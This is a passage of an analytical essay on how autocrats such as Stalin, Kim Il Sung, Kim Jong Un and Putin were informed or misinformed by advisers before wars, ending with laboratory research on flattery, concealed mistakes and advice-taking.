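The promise of an uprising was the weakest. Kim himself had told Soviet diplomats in January that "partisans will not decide the question", according to *Telegram Shtykov to Vyshinsky on a Luncheon* (Shtykov, 1950). *New Evidence on the Korean War*, a collection of Soviet documents edited by Person (2010), shows that repression had cut the southern communists' party from 900,000 members to 240,000 by the end of 1948, and that it was still shrinking. Pak's 200,000 may therefore have been a fair count of names on a list, but many of those people could not have led an uprising.

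Kim Dalsam, a partisan commander who had just escaped to the North, wrote on 3 April that his force had fallen from 420 men to 370 and was essentially cut off from the population. Yet even he wrote that the peasants might rise at any time. On 6 May the Soviet embassy reported that Pyongyang had lost contact with most of the partisan units. The embassy's memorandum reached the foreign ministry in Moscow about a month before the invasion, but there is no sign that Stalin saw it.

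Pak had a personal reason to exaggerate, because he needed reunification to recover his political base in the South. The historian Shin Bok-ryong, writing in The Korea Daily's *Guerrilla warfare in the Korean War*, doubts that Kim fully believed him. Kim repeated the promise of an uprising anyway, probably because it helped his case with Stalin. So ambition seems to have distorted what Kim and Pak told Stalin more than fear did.

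Stalin also required Kim to get Mao Zedong's approval, which might have exposed the plan's weaknesses. In May Mao warned Kim that the Americans could intervene. Kim answered with Stalin's argument that the Americans had left China without fighting. Mao depended on his new alliance with Moscow and could not easily refuse, so Stalin could learn little from his consent about whether the plan was sound. The Koreans then gave the Soviet ambassador in Beijing a more encouraging account of the conversation than the Chinese did.

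The original plan was to start with fighting at Ongjin, to hide who had attacked first. On 21 June Kim reported that the South had discovered the plan, and he asked to attack along the whole border instead. Stalin agreed the same day. Weathersby considers this a disastrous mistake, because such an invasion reminded Western leaders of the Second World War. *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined* (Matray, 2002) argues that Kim was exploiting Stalin's fears to get the full-scale war he had always wanted. Kim's report was at least exaggerated, since the attack caught many southern soldiers on weekend leave.

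### What the Americans signalled

On 12 January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defence line in the Pacific that ran through Japan and the Philippines and left out South Korea. He also said that countries outside the line could look to the United Nations if their own resistance was not enough, but critics have blamed his speech for the war ever since.

Matray finds only one released Soviet document in which communist leaders discussed the speech, and that discussion was about China. Kim did not mention the speech when he lobbied Soviet diplomats five days after it. But a former Soviet official told historians that Stalin had studied it carefully. Matray concludes that the speech had no perceptible effect, which is a little too confident given how many documents from these months are missing.

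Weathersby thinks Stalin relied more on a secret American policy paper from December 1949, which drew a similar line. She suggests he got it from the British spy Donald Maclean, but Maclean had left Washington in 1948, so someone else would have had to supply it. In an interview with American RadioWorks, she said Stalin had read American policy correctly but had not expected the Americans to change their minds.

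If Weathersby is right, better advisers could have told Stalin only that American policy might change. Some signs of this appeared in the spring, when Congress approved aid for South Korea and senior American officials visited Seoul. But Truman did not decide to fight until after the invasion.

Some historians doubt that Stalin was misinformed. *Stalin's Korean U-Turn* (Kim Donggil, 2011) traces Stalin's change of mind to the treaty negotiations with China, in which the Soviet Union lost its privileges there and he came to mistrust Mao more. The Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* discusses a letter implying that he meant to use Chinese intervention in Korea to shift the world balance of power. But Stalin wrote it in August 1950, when he had to explain to his allies the Soviet absence from the Security Council, which had left him unable to veto the American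 response. In June he had barred Soviet crews from the North's landing ships to avoid giving the Americans a pretext to intervene, so he probably wanted to keep the United States out of the war.

Deterrence therefore worked on Stalin in 1949 and failed in 1950, although his advisers were no freer to speak in the first year than in the second. The main change was that he thought the Americans were less likely to fight. He also limited his risk by telling Kim in April that no Soviet troops would come, and when Kim asked for some that autumn, he replied, "Ask China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mao, Stalin Gave Kim OK to Wage War, Documents Say*. In October he was briefly ready to let North Korea's army evacuate the country. Stalin misjudged whether the Americans would defend South Korea, but he always feared fighting them directly.

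Kim was risking much more. By 29 September he and Pak were pleading with Stalin for foreign troops (telegram, Wilson Center Digital Archive). Only China's intervention saved the regime. Kim later blamed Pak for promising an uprising that did not happen, and a North Korean court sentenced Pak to death in 1955.

But Kim did not yet rule unchallenged in 1950. The CIA's *The Korean Labor Party and the Kim Il-song Regime* describes a power struggle between him and Pak that began before the war. In 1956 other colleagues openly criticised him and he then purged them, though scholars cited in the *Cold War International History Project Bulletin, Issue 16* disagree about whether they had seriously threatened his position. The 1950 decision is therefore imperfect evidence about the more personalist regime his grandson inherited.

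### Small attacks, but no second invasion

In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill South Korea's president at his residence. Two days later North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, killing one sailor and holding 82 others for eleven months. It freed them after an American general signed an apology that he had disowned moments earlier. Less than four months later, North Korean fighters shot down an American reconnaissance plane with 31 men on board. President Nixon considered retaliating but decided against it.

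The United States reacted differently in August 1976, when North Korean soldiers with axes killed two American officers supervising the trimming of a tree in the border zone. Three days later, American and South Korean troops cut the tree down while bombers flew nearby and an aircraft carrier stood offshore. North Korean soldiers watched without interfering. Kim Il Sung sent a message the same day calling the killings regrettable but did not accept blame.

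North Korean agents killed 21 people in Rangoon in 1983, including four South Korean ministers, and 115 on a South Korean airliner in 1987. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, but Pyongyang denied responsibility. South Korea cut most trade with the North but did not strike back. That November North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island and killed four people. This time South Korea returned fire, and it loosened its rules for doing so. North Korea has not killed as many South Koreans in a single attack since.

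One reading of this record is that deterrence has held. American troops stayed in the South after the war, and the United States kept nuclear weapons there from 1958 to 1991. In April 1975, when the communists were about to win in Vietnam, Kim Il Sung said in Beijing that Korea would lose only its dividing line in a war and would be reunified. He found no Chinese support for a war and did not attack. His allies' reluctance may have restrained him as much as American power did.

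The other reading is that North Korea's leaders learned how much they could do without being punished. They attacked again soon after the weak responses to the *Pueblo* and the *Cheonan*, and became more careful after the stronger responses of 1976 and late 2010. Four cases are too few to prove this, and the bombings of the 1980s show that the caution after 1976 had limits.

These readings are compatible. Suppose a small attack is worth 5 to the ruler and carries a 20% chance of a reprisal costing 10. The expected loss is only 2, so an accurately informed ruler would attack. An invasion might be worth 50 but carry a 95% chance of losing 100. A ruler who put that chance at only 60% would still hold back, because the expected loss of 60 exceeds the gain. The decades without an invasion therefore show only that any errors by North Korea's leaders have been too small to make an invasion look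 worthwhile, not that the leaders judge risks accurately.

The small attacks require finer judgment, because a leader can easily misjudge how the other side will respond to a sunken ship. They also depend on the leader's control over subordinates. In 1972 Kim told a South Korean envoy that extremists had organised the 1968 raid on the president's residence without his knowledge. He had good reason to deny responsibility, and his claim is hard to believe.

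### How outsiders study a closed regime

For Kim Jong Un, who took power in 2011, there are no leaked tapes or minutes comparable to those for Saddam or Khrushchev. The main available sources are useful for different things.

| Source | Most reliable for | Least reliable for | A case that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State media | Laws, speeches and who appears in public | Private disagreements | It has shown officials alive after reports of their execution |
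| Defectors | How institutions worked when they served in them | Recent events close to Kim | In 2020 one said he was 99% sure that Kim was dead, just before Kim reappeared |
| South Korean intelligence | Troop movements and weapons | The fate of individuals | It revealed in October 2024 that troops were going to Russia, six months before Pyongyang admitted it |
| Satellite images | Ships, buildings and launch sites | Intentions and conversations | They independently showed a destroyer on its side after a failed launch |

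Reports can seem to confirm one another when they all come from a single anonymous source. Sources may also have something to gain. A defector may want attention or a political career, and a South Korean government may benefit from portraying Kim as unstable or ready to negotiate.

Stories about executions need particular care. In February 2016 South Korean officials told reporters that Kim had executed his army chief, Ri Yong Gil. Three months later state media reported Ri's appointment to a senior party body. Kim did have his uncle, Jang Song Thaek, executed in 2013, as state media announced. The claim that he had a defence minister killed in 2015, partly for dozing off at a meeting, rests mainly on South Korean intelligence. The minister disappeared from public life, but how and why he died is uncertain.

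### What reaches Kim Jong Un

Ken Gause, an American specialist on the North Korean leadership, described a system under Kim Jong Un's father in which agencies reported separately to the leader and had little contact with one another, much like Jost's siloed system. Kim holds formal party meetings much more often than his father did, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone argues with him there. Defectors say that senior officials receive restricted summaries of foreign news, so he is unlikely to depend entirely on his own propaganda.

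The best-documented test of Kim Jong Un's information is his summit with Donald Trump in Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted most of the important sanctions imposed since 2016. Trump wanted more and left without an agreement. He told reporters that the Americans had raised a second nuclear site and that the North Koreans seemed surprised the Americans knew about it.

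American officials said their North Korean counterparts had lacked the authority to discuss the nuclear programme beforehand. If so, Kim's own rules kept his negotiators from finding out what Trump would accept. But Trump also often made decisions himself, and even a well-informed North Korean diplomat could have expected him to take the deal. The failure may have come partly from a reasonable guess about an unpredictable president.

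In May 2019 the South Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* reported that Kim had executed his envoy Kim Hyok Chol and sent the senior negotiator, Kim Yong Chol, to forced labour. Days later state media showed Kim Yong Chol sitting near the leader at a concert. In July South Korean intelligence said the envoy was probably alive too. Choe Son Hui, who had publicly defended Kim's position in Hanoi, became foreign minister in 2022. Ri Il Kyu, a diplomat who defected in 2023, said that Ri Yong Ho, the foreign minister at the time of the summit, later went to a prison camp, but there is little other evidence for this. The failure in Hanoi clearly damaged some careers, but it is much less certain that anyone was killed for it.

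Kim Jong Un's reaction to a failed ship launch is better documented. On 21 May 2025 he watched a new 5,000-tonne destroyer slide off its ramp at Chongjin and tip over. State media reported the accident the next day and quoted him calling it a criminal act caused by carelessness. The authorities detained several shipyard officials and a deputy director of the party's munitions department. Kim demanded repairs before a party meeting in late June, and workers relaunched the ship on 12 June. In January 2026 state media reported that he had dismissed a deputy premier, Yang Sung Ho, on the spot for mismanaging a machine factory's modernisation.

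These cases show that Kim does not always hide failure from the public. In 2021 he told a party congress that the country had missed its economic targets in almost every sector. After a spy satellite failed to reach orbit in 2024, he told the scientists that failure was part of making progress. But punishing the shipyard officials may have taught others to conceal faults they could fix later, and the late-June deadline gave engineers a reason to hide any damage that remained. A faulty missile guidance system or a doubtful estimate of American intentions would be easier to conceal than a ship that capsized while Kim watched.

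Claims about who influences Kim are even weaker. His sister, Kim Yo Jong, signs harsh statements about South Korea and the United States and often appears beside him. This shows that he trusts her to speak for the regime, but not that she can change his mind. Ri Il Kyu, who worked at the North Korean embassy in Cuba, has said that Kim knows little about diplomacy, but in that post Ri would have had few chances to judge this for himself.

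### The 2022 nuclear law and Kim's view of risk

In September 2022 North Korea passed a law that gives Kim sole command of its nuclear weapons. It permits their use if a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command has begun or appears imminent. If an attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance.

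The law is meant to convince foreign governments that killing Kim would not save them from retaliation. South Korea has openly planned since 2016 to strike the North's leaders in response to a nuclear attack, so his fear of being killed has some basis. In January 2026, a day after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Kim watched a missile test and said that recent international events showed why his country needed its nuclear forces. Kim evidently cares about surviving, since he prepares so carefully against his own removal.

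But the law also makes false alarms more dangerous. If Kim wrongly believed an attack on him was about to begin, he might use nuclear weapons first. If he lost contact with his commanders, they might have to decide whether he was dead, a risk that also existed with Saddam's missile force in 1991. Nobody outside the regime knows whether it has built an automatic system or only announced one to frighten its enemies.

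An American intelligence estimate declassified in June 2023 judged that Kim would most likely keep using his nuclear weapons for coercion through 2030, and that he was much less likely to try to conquer the South. It warned that he might take greater conventional risks as his arsenal grew, because he would expect the arsenal to prevent a strong response. On this view, Kim can be deterred but might overestimate how much his weapons protect him.

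Robert Carlin and Siegfried Hecker, two Americans with long experience of North Korea, were more alarmed. In January 2024 they wrote that Kim had made a strategic decision to go to war, as his grandfather had in 1950. They relied heavily on changes in official language, including Kim's abandonment of peaceful reunification. Critics pointed out that he was sending Russia large amounts of ammunition that he would have needed for a war of his own. He has not attacked in the nearly three years since. Later in 2024 he sent thousands of soldiers to fight for Russia. Many died, but the deployment brought little risk of an attack on North Korea.

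## Russia's invasion of Ukraine, seen through leaks and intelligence disclosures

On 24 February 2022, Vladimir Putin sent forces towards Kyiv, expecting to replace Ukraine's government within days. Russian troops retreated from the capital less than six weeks later, and the war is now in its fifth year. Moscow's files on the decision are closed, so the evidence comes from documents that Ukraine's security services obtained, intelligence that Western governments chose to publish, and anonymous officials. Almost all of these sources had an interest in how the invasion was portrayed.

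### What the FSB found in Ukraine

Putin got much of his information about Ukraine from the Fifth Service of the FSB, the Russian security agency that succeeded the KGB. The Fifth Service's Ukraine unit grew from 30 officers in 2019 to as many as 160 by the summer of 2021, according to Ukrainian officials whom Miller and Belton interviewed for the Washington Post investigation *Russia's spies misread Ukraine and misled Kremlin as war loomed* (2022). Just before the invasion, FSB officers told informants to leave Kyiv but leave their keys behind so that Russian staff could use their homes.

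A polling firm with close ties to the FSB found little sign that Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops. In April 2021, 84% of the people it polled said they would regard a further Russian advance as an occupation, and 2% as a liberation. In late January 2022, 48% said they were ready to defend Ukraine.

The FSB unit commissioned more surveys that February. *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, by two analysts at RUSI, a London defence institute, describes the results. Only 27% of Ukrainians trusted the presidency and 11% the parliament, but 68% trusted the army. Forty per cent said they would not defend the country, and about half of those said they would "adapt and survive" in a war. They lived disproportionately in the south and east.

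An optimist could read these figures as favoring an invasion. If 48% of Ukrainians were ready to fight, Russia would face millions of opponents, but an FSB officer could also report that most Ukrainians were not committed to resisting. Officials told Miller and Belton that the FSB kept sending the Kremlin rosy assessments, but it is unclear whether the agency also passed on the survey results accurately.

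Even an honest report of the surveys might have misled Putin. The RUSI analysts point out that the surveys may have measured opinion correctly in early February but revealed little about how people would react to being bombed. Ukraine's own officials were surprised by the reaction. On the second day of the war, one security official hesitated to call his subordinates because he feared they had gone over to Russia. They answered and carried out his orders with a precision he had rarely seen.

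Ukraine supplied much of this material and wanted to discredit the FSB. The RUSI analysts saw the original documents and tried to verify them, and Western officials confirmed key details for the Post. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IStories* (2022) summarises a separate investigation by Russian journalists, which found that Fifth Service officers had a reputation for "selling air" and reading too much into their information. That account fits the leaked documents, but it points to incompetence at least as much as fear.

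Putin also heard from Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician and businessman whose daughter is Putin's godchild. Officials citing intercepted communications said Medvedchuk was in direct contact with Putin and was the most prominent of several allies who assured Moscow that the Ukrainian government would collapse. Ukraine had charged him with treason in 2021, so he had much to gain from a change of government, as did Pak Hon-yong when he promised Stalin an uprising in South Korea. Konstantin Zatulin, who runs a Moscow institute close to the FSB, blamed Medvedchuk and other Kremlin allies in Ukraine for exaggerating. But Zatulin's institute had urged Russia to reassert control over Ukraine, so he had a reason to blame others.

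### Isolation and a televised meeting

Putin met few people in person during the pandemic. Madhani and Merchant (2022) reported in *Putin’s ‘yes men’ advisers are lying to him about the invasion* that American officials thought this might have made it harder for accurate information to reach him. An investigation published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund concludes that isolation left him relying mostly on reports from his former colleagues in the security services. A leader who relies on written reports can still be well informed, but he has fewer chances to hear someone contradict them.

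On 21 February 2022 Putin held a televised meeting of his Security Council. The Kremlin's transcript, *Security Council meeting* (2022), records him saying that he had not discussed anything with anyone in advance. He asked the members whether Russia should recognise two separatist republics in eastern Ukraine, but not whether it should invade the rest of the country.

Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, suggested giving Western governments a last chance to make Kyiv accept a settlement. Putin told him twice to speak plainly. Naryshkin then said he supported making the republics part of Russia, and Putin reminded him that this was not the question. When Dmitry Kozak, who handled the negotiations over eastern Ukraine, tried to discuss annexation, Putin told him to keep to the negotiations.

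The meeting was partly a performance, so it is weak evidence of how Putin took advice in private. The prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, said that the government had spent months preparing for the consequences of recognition, which suggests the discussion was less spontaneous than Putin claimed. But any official with doubts about the coming war could see how Putin treated a spy chief who hesitated over recognition, a much smaller step.

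### The claim that advisers were afraid

On 30 March, five weeks into the war, the White House said that Putin felt misled by the military and that his senior advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly his army was performing or how much sanctions were hurting the economy. Reporters asked the communications director, Kate Bedingfield, how confident the government was and whether she could give more examples, but she declined to add anything (*Press Briefing by Communications Director Kate Bedingfield*, 2022).

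Bedingfield said the government was not trying to change Putin's thinking, but an unnamed American official told Madhani and Merchant that the administration hoped the disclosure would prod him to reconsider his options. The disclosure could also have increased his distrust of his generals, which would have suited Washington.

Jeremy Fleming, the head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, repeated the claim the next day. In *Director GCHQ's speech on global security amid war in Ukraine* (Fleming, 2022), he openly described the release of intelligence as part of a contest over information. He also said that the advisers were afraid, but that the extent of the misjudgments "must be crystal clear to the regime". If so, their fear may have kept bad news from Putin only briefly.

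Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that the Americans did not understand Putin or how the Kremlin made decisions, according to Interfax's *Kremlin concerned about Washington's lack of understanding of Russian decision-making mechanism*. He would have denied the claim whether or not it was true. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin denies US, UK claims that Putin misled over Ukraine* (2022) noted that nobody could independently confirm the Western reports.

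The Americans did give one specific example, saying Putin had not known that his army was using conscripts in Ukraine. Russia's public statements offer some support for this. On 8 March Putin promised that no conscripts were fighting, and the next day his defence ministry admitted that some were. He may have been misinformed, or he may have lied and then let the ministry take the blame.

The claim mostly concerned what Putin heard after the invasion. In March 2022, Edward Arnold, a researcher at RUSI, said that one of the "main unknowns" was what Putin had been told before and during the war (iNews, *Putin’s advisers aren’t giving him the ‘full truth’*, 2022).

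### Misinformed, convinced or gambling

The political scientist Erica Frantz predicted in 2009 that yes men would lead personalist rulers into mistakes abroad. Early in the war, she told the podcast host Grossmann that the invasion was a huge miscalculation, which she attributed to the poor information available inside Putin's regime. Egorov and Sonin later built their model of disloyal advisers around the same case. But Medvedchuk and the FSB apparently hoped to gain from Putin's success, and the leaks contain little sign of advisers who hoped to gain from his fall, which is the motive the model assumes.

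Another explanation is that no adviser could have changed Putin's mind. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people and that Western powers had turned Ukraine against Russia. RUSI's *No War for Old Spies* blames the intelligence failures on outdated Soviet attitudes, which Putin shared with the old KGB men around him. Advisers who share a leader's mistaken beliefs can mislead him even if they aren't afraid of him.

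Reuters reported in September 2022 that, as the war began, Kozak had negotiated a provisional deal to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and that Putin rejected it because he now wanted to take territory. Reuters relied on three people close to the Russian leadership, and the Kremlin denied the story. If the story is true, an accurate report about NATO would not have satisfied Putin, because he also wanted territory.

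The third explanation is that Putin took a gamble that looked reasonable in military terms. Many Western analysts expected Russia to win. In early February General Mark Milley, America's most senior officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. *Russia 'is trying to salvage a military fiasco'* (Lemire, Ward and Forgey, 2022) reports that by late March American officials were reviewing how they had so badly misjudged the Russian army's strength. The Western analysts had not been flattering Putin, so much of his mistake about his army could have happened under any form of government.

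But Western analysts did not share all of his expectations. The RUSI analysts, writing as the invasion began, thought Russia could defeat the Ukrainian army but called an occupation "a major gamble". They thought Russia might face a long insurgency run from western Ukraine, where the FSB had not planned occupation governments.

The difference matters because Putin needed his army to win the battles and Ukrainians to then accept a new government. Suppose he valued a quick victory at 50 and a long war at -100. He should then have invaded only if he saw at least a 67% chance of a quick victory. If he saw a 90% chance of each condition being met, the combined chance would be 81%, and he would invade. Someone who agreed about the army but saw only a 40% chance that Ukrainians would accept a new government would put the combined chance at 36% and advise against invading.

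Accurate warnings appeared in Russia before the invasion. On 3 February 2022 Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel who had served on the general staff, wrote in a Moscow military newspaper that Ukrainians would not greet Russian soldiers with flowers, that air strikes would not decide the war in hours and that the West would send Ukraine weapons. Kremlin officials could have read the article, but it is not publicly known whether Putin did or whether anyone passed its warnings on to him.

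What Putin would have done with an honest forecast is also uncertain. He has kept fighting for more than four years since learning that Ukrainians would resist. That suggests he values victory very highly, though leaders often find it harder to abandon a war than to decide against starting one. An honest forecast might well have led him to plan a smaller or slower war in the east, but it is less likely that it would have made him leave Ukraine alone.

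### Whether deterrence failed

Western governments warned Putin clearly and directly. President Joe Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow in November 2021 and threatened severe economic sanctions in a video call with Putin that December. The United States also published much of what it knew about the invasion plans. But the day after the call, Biden said that sending American forces to fight Russia in Ukraine was "not in the cards".

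The West had therefore not attempted deterrence in the narrow sense of threatening military retaliation. It had threatened sanctions, which count as deterrence under the wider definition, and that threat failed. Russian officials had taken it seriously enough to prepare for sanctions. At the Security Council meeting, deputy chairman Dmitry Medvedev predicted overwhelming pressure from abroad but said that the West would eventually tire of it and ask to resume talks. As president in 2008, he had recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia, and relations with the West had recovered soon afterwards.

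Medvedev underestimated how long the pressure would last, but Western governments had not said in advance everything they would do. Within days of the invasion they froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said in March that nobody predicting the sanctions could have imagined the freeze. The countries involved agreed on it only after the invasion had begun, so he could have been surprised even if advisers had not been afraid to speak frankly.

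The strength of Ukraine's own army should have been the main deterrent, but Putin and Washington both badly underrated it. Miller and Belton report that American pessimism about Ukraine contributed to the initial hesitation to send heavy weapons that could have made its defence look more formidable before the invasion.

Putin misjudged an opponent he thought was weak, and accepted an economic punishment he thought would fade. This is poor evidence that he would underestimate a threat of war from the United States.

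### Restraint towards NATO and the autumn of 2022

Putin has not openly attacked a NATO country, although several have armed Ukraine throughout the war and weapons for Ukraine pass through Poland. At the meeting on 21 February, he told his colleagues that NATO's mutual defence clause would require every member to fight for any other that came under attack. He was arguing against Ukrainian membership and may have exaggerated, but he evidently regarded the clause as a danger.

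Putin also had little to gain from attacking NATO while its members were avoiding war with him. In March 2022 Biden refused to help supply Ukraine with Polish fighter jets, partly because he feared this would lead to direct conflict with Russia. An attack on Poland could have removed that restraint.

The danger of nuclear war seemed greatest that autumn. In September Ukrainian troops broke through Russian lines near Kharkiv. Putin called up 300,000 reservists, declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia and said he would use all available means to defend Russian territory, adding that this was not a bluff. In October his defence minister phoned Western counterparts to accuse Ukraine of preparing a radioactive "dirty bomb". They feared the accusation was a pretext for escalation.

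American intelligence picked up senior Russian officers discussing when they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, according to the New York Times, though Putin was not part of the conversation. Burns said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of this. American agencies reportedly thought the chance of nuclear use could reach 50% if Russia's defences in the south collapsed.

Washington warned publicly of "catastrophic consequences" and gave Moscow more detail in private. In November Burns met Naryshkin in Ankara to repeat the warning. Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, said in 2024 that the Americans had threatened to respond to a nuclear explosion, even one that killed nobody, by destroying Russian targets in Ukraine with conventional weapons. Medvedev denied that the Americans had made this threat.

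McDermott noted in 2023 that observers disagreed about whether threats of massive retaliation could deter Putin from using nuclear weapons. There is a similar dispute about why he did not use them in 2022:

- American threats may have stopped him. They were direct, and they reached people close to him.
- China and India may have mattered as much. Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in early November, and Burns thought that he and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had influenced Moscow.
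- A nuclear weapon might have achieved little. Ukrainian troops were spread out, and Putin himself said in late October that there was no political or military sense in a nuclear strike.
- The threats may have been a bluff, meant to frighten the West out of sending more weapons.

The collapse that American officials feared also never happened. In November Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in good order, and tens of thousands of soldiers escaped across the Dnieper. Like Saddam Hussein in 1991, Putin never faced the emergency in which he would have been most likely to use his worst weapons.

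The public record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and most of them involve some fear of consequences. A ruler who sees little use in a nuclear strike can be deterred by a weaker threat, but he still has to recognise what he would lose by ordering one. American officials were relying on Putin to recognise this. At the briefing where Bedingfield called him misinformed about his own army, she also warned of "severe consequences" if Russia used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

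Later events also tested Putin's warnings to the West. In August 2024 Ukrainian forces invaded the Russian region of Kursk, and in November Biden let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia. Putin loosened Russia's official conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new ballistic missile without a nuclear warhead at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia notified the United States about half an hour beforehand, presumably so that nobody would mistake the launch for a nuclear attack.

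Putin has been less cautious where Russia can deny responsibility. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for sabotage across Europe, including parcels that caught fire at depots in Germany and Britain in July 2024. According to the New York Times, American officials feared that the parcels were a trial run for attacks on cargo planes, but did not know whether Putin had ordered the operation or even knew about it. They warned his senior aides, and the fires seemed to stop. If that account is right, the warning may have worked either by deterring Putin or by alerting him to what his own officers were doing.

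### What Putin hears in 2025 and 2026

Russian officials have continued to report victories that did not happen. *Putin clings to phantom victories as generals feed him battlefield fiction*, the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press' summary of a Financial Times report, describes one case. CNN's *As NATO meets, Putin is weighing his options in Ukraine* describes another. *Как генералы обманывают Путина* (2026) ("How the generals deceive Putin"), the Belarusian opposition site Charter 97's translation of an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, describes a third.

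| Date | Russian claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A general told Putin that Kupiansk was under Russian control, and Putin gave him a medal | Three days later Volodymyr Zelensky filmed himself at the entrance to the town |
| Summer 2026 | The defence ministry said it had taken Kostyantynivka | The town was still heavily contested |
| November 2026 | Negotiators in Abu Dhabi said Russia had taken half of the part of Donbas that Ukraine actually holds | Zelensky produced videos from the places concerned |

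In June 2026 two former senior Kremlin officials told the Financial Times that Putin was increasingly deluded about the army's progress and its technology, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Former top officials say Putin being misled about progress of war* (2026). At the time, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that maps the fighting, judged that Ukraine had largely halted Russia's spring and summer offensive. Former officials may know how the Kremlin works, but they may no longer see what reaches Putin's desk, and they may resent him.

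Rob Lee, an American specialist on the Russian military, gives a plausible reason for the false reports. Charter 97 quotes him as saying that commanders receive unrealistic objectives and deadlines, and distort their reports because they fear losing their posts. Unlike Stalin's officers, they do not need to fear execution.

But Putin may also repeat false claims that he does not believe. The Atlantic Council argues that his claims are aimed mainly at convincing Western leaders that supporting Ukraine is futile. The Institute for the Study of War read the claim about Kostyantynivka as an attempt to persuade the White House that Russia was advancing. Zelensky has an interest in Washington discounting anything Putin says, and his remark that Putin lives in "a different reality" gives it a reason to.

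The Kupiansk case is better evidence that Putin was deceived, because he decorated the general in public and Zelensky embarrassed them both within days. If Putin had known that Ukrainian troops could still reach the town, he would probably have waited. By mid-June 2026, however, he was publicly admitting some setbacks, so he must have heard some bad news. The Institute for the Study of War thought he was trying to appear better informed, according to NV's *Putin admits some Russian frontline failures* (2026). Yet on 28 June he gave another detailed account of the front. Re:Russia (2026), an analysis site run by Russian exiles, contrasted that account with a crisis in the actual fighting.

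People who give bad news in public still run a risk. In 2026 Andrei Klepach lost his job as an economist at Russia's national development bank after a speech became public in which he dismissed hopes of a Ukrainian collapse and predicted a social crisis in Russia.

False reports could prolong the war by making victory look close, but Putin might fight on even with accurate ones. Pavel Luzin, a Russian military analyst, told The Moscow Times (2025) that the government regarded the war as a matter of survival and legitimacy and could not pause for political reasons, even though it badly needed to. Putin's generals could not have hidden from him the Ukrainian strikes on Russian supply lines, refineries and large cities, which by August 2026 had put Russia "off balance", in the words of Andrew Weiss of the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

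Putin also knows about the American nuclear arsenal without being told by his generals. But he needs honest advice from them to judge whether his army could seize a small part of a NATO country before the alliance responded. If he believes his generals' reports from Ukraine, he may overrate his army's chances.

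## Experiments on flattery, and whether AI advisers would help

Researchers can't test what Putin would have done about Ukraine if his generals had been braver. In experiments, they can change one thing at a time, such as how powerful someone feels, and measure what happens, but the participants are mostly students and office workers. Researchers have also begun to test AI models, which have no career to protect, so a ruler might learn from them what his officials won't tell him.

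### Hiding mistakes from a manager

People dislike those who bring them bad news, even when the messenger is not to blame, according to research that Warren (2019) describes for the British Psychological Society in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality*. In an example from Clark's *Who is going to tell the boss the bad news?*, participants played a game for a $2 prize, and those who lost disliked the person who told them the result much more than the winners did.

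Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026), in *The Honesty Penalty*, tested whether people hide mistakes to avoid this kind of blame. Each team in their laboratory experiments had a manager and two workers. The manager chose between an ambitious project, which always failed if either worker had made a mistake, and a safe one that paid a moderate amount either way. Only the workers knew about their own mistakes. Admitting a mistake let the manager switch to the safe project, which left the whole team better off, but the manager could then cut either worker's pay.

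Workers hid 34% of their mistakes in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the first, managers punished workers who admitted a mistake more than those who concealed one. The punishments were too small to explain all the concealment, so embarrassment probably contributed. A worker could also stay quiet and hope the other worker would admit the mistake.

That last result matters for a ruler who consults several advisers. A second adviser makes betrayal riskier in Egorov and Sonin's model, so the ruler can appoint more competent people, but in the laboratory a second witness gave each worker an excuse to say nothing.

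Sloof and colleagues had also expected people to hide the most expensive mistakes most often. In their model, a manager punishes a worker according to this formula:

*punishment = b × share of blame × (pay from success − pay from failure) − h × share of credit × money saved by the report*

Here b is how much the manager cares about blame, and h is how much the manager cares about honesty. Suppose both are 0.5, success pays 100, failure pays 20 and the safe project pays 50. One worker reports a mistake, and the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the silent worker made one too. The honest worker gets 90% of the blame and all the credit, so he loses 36 for blame and gains 15 for honesty, a net loss of 21. The silent worker loses 4. If success had paid 180, the honest worker would lose 57 and the silent worker 8.

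When Sloof and colleagues asked people to imagine such a situation, blame rose with the size of the loss. But in the experiments with real money, larger losses led to neither heavier punishment nor more concealment. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the worst news is not always the most likely to be hidden. However, the workers risked only a little money, whereas Saddam Hussein's health minister lost his life.

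### How power affects the listener

Advice also fails when the person in charge ignores it. Psychologists measure this with a quantity called the weight on advice:

*weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (adviser's answer − first answer)*

Someone who guesses that a jar contains $20, hears a guess of $40 and changes his answer to $25 gives the advice a weight of 0.25. Most people give advice less weight than their own opinion. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found average weights of 0.32 for advisers who seemed bad, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.48 for those who seemed good.

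*The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports four studies of whether power leads people to give advice even less weight.

| Participants | How power varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
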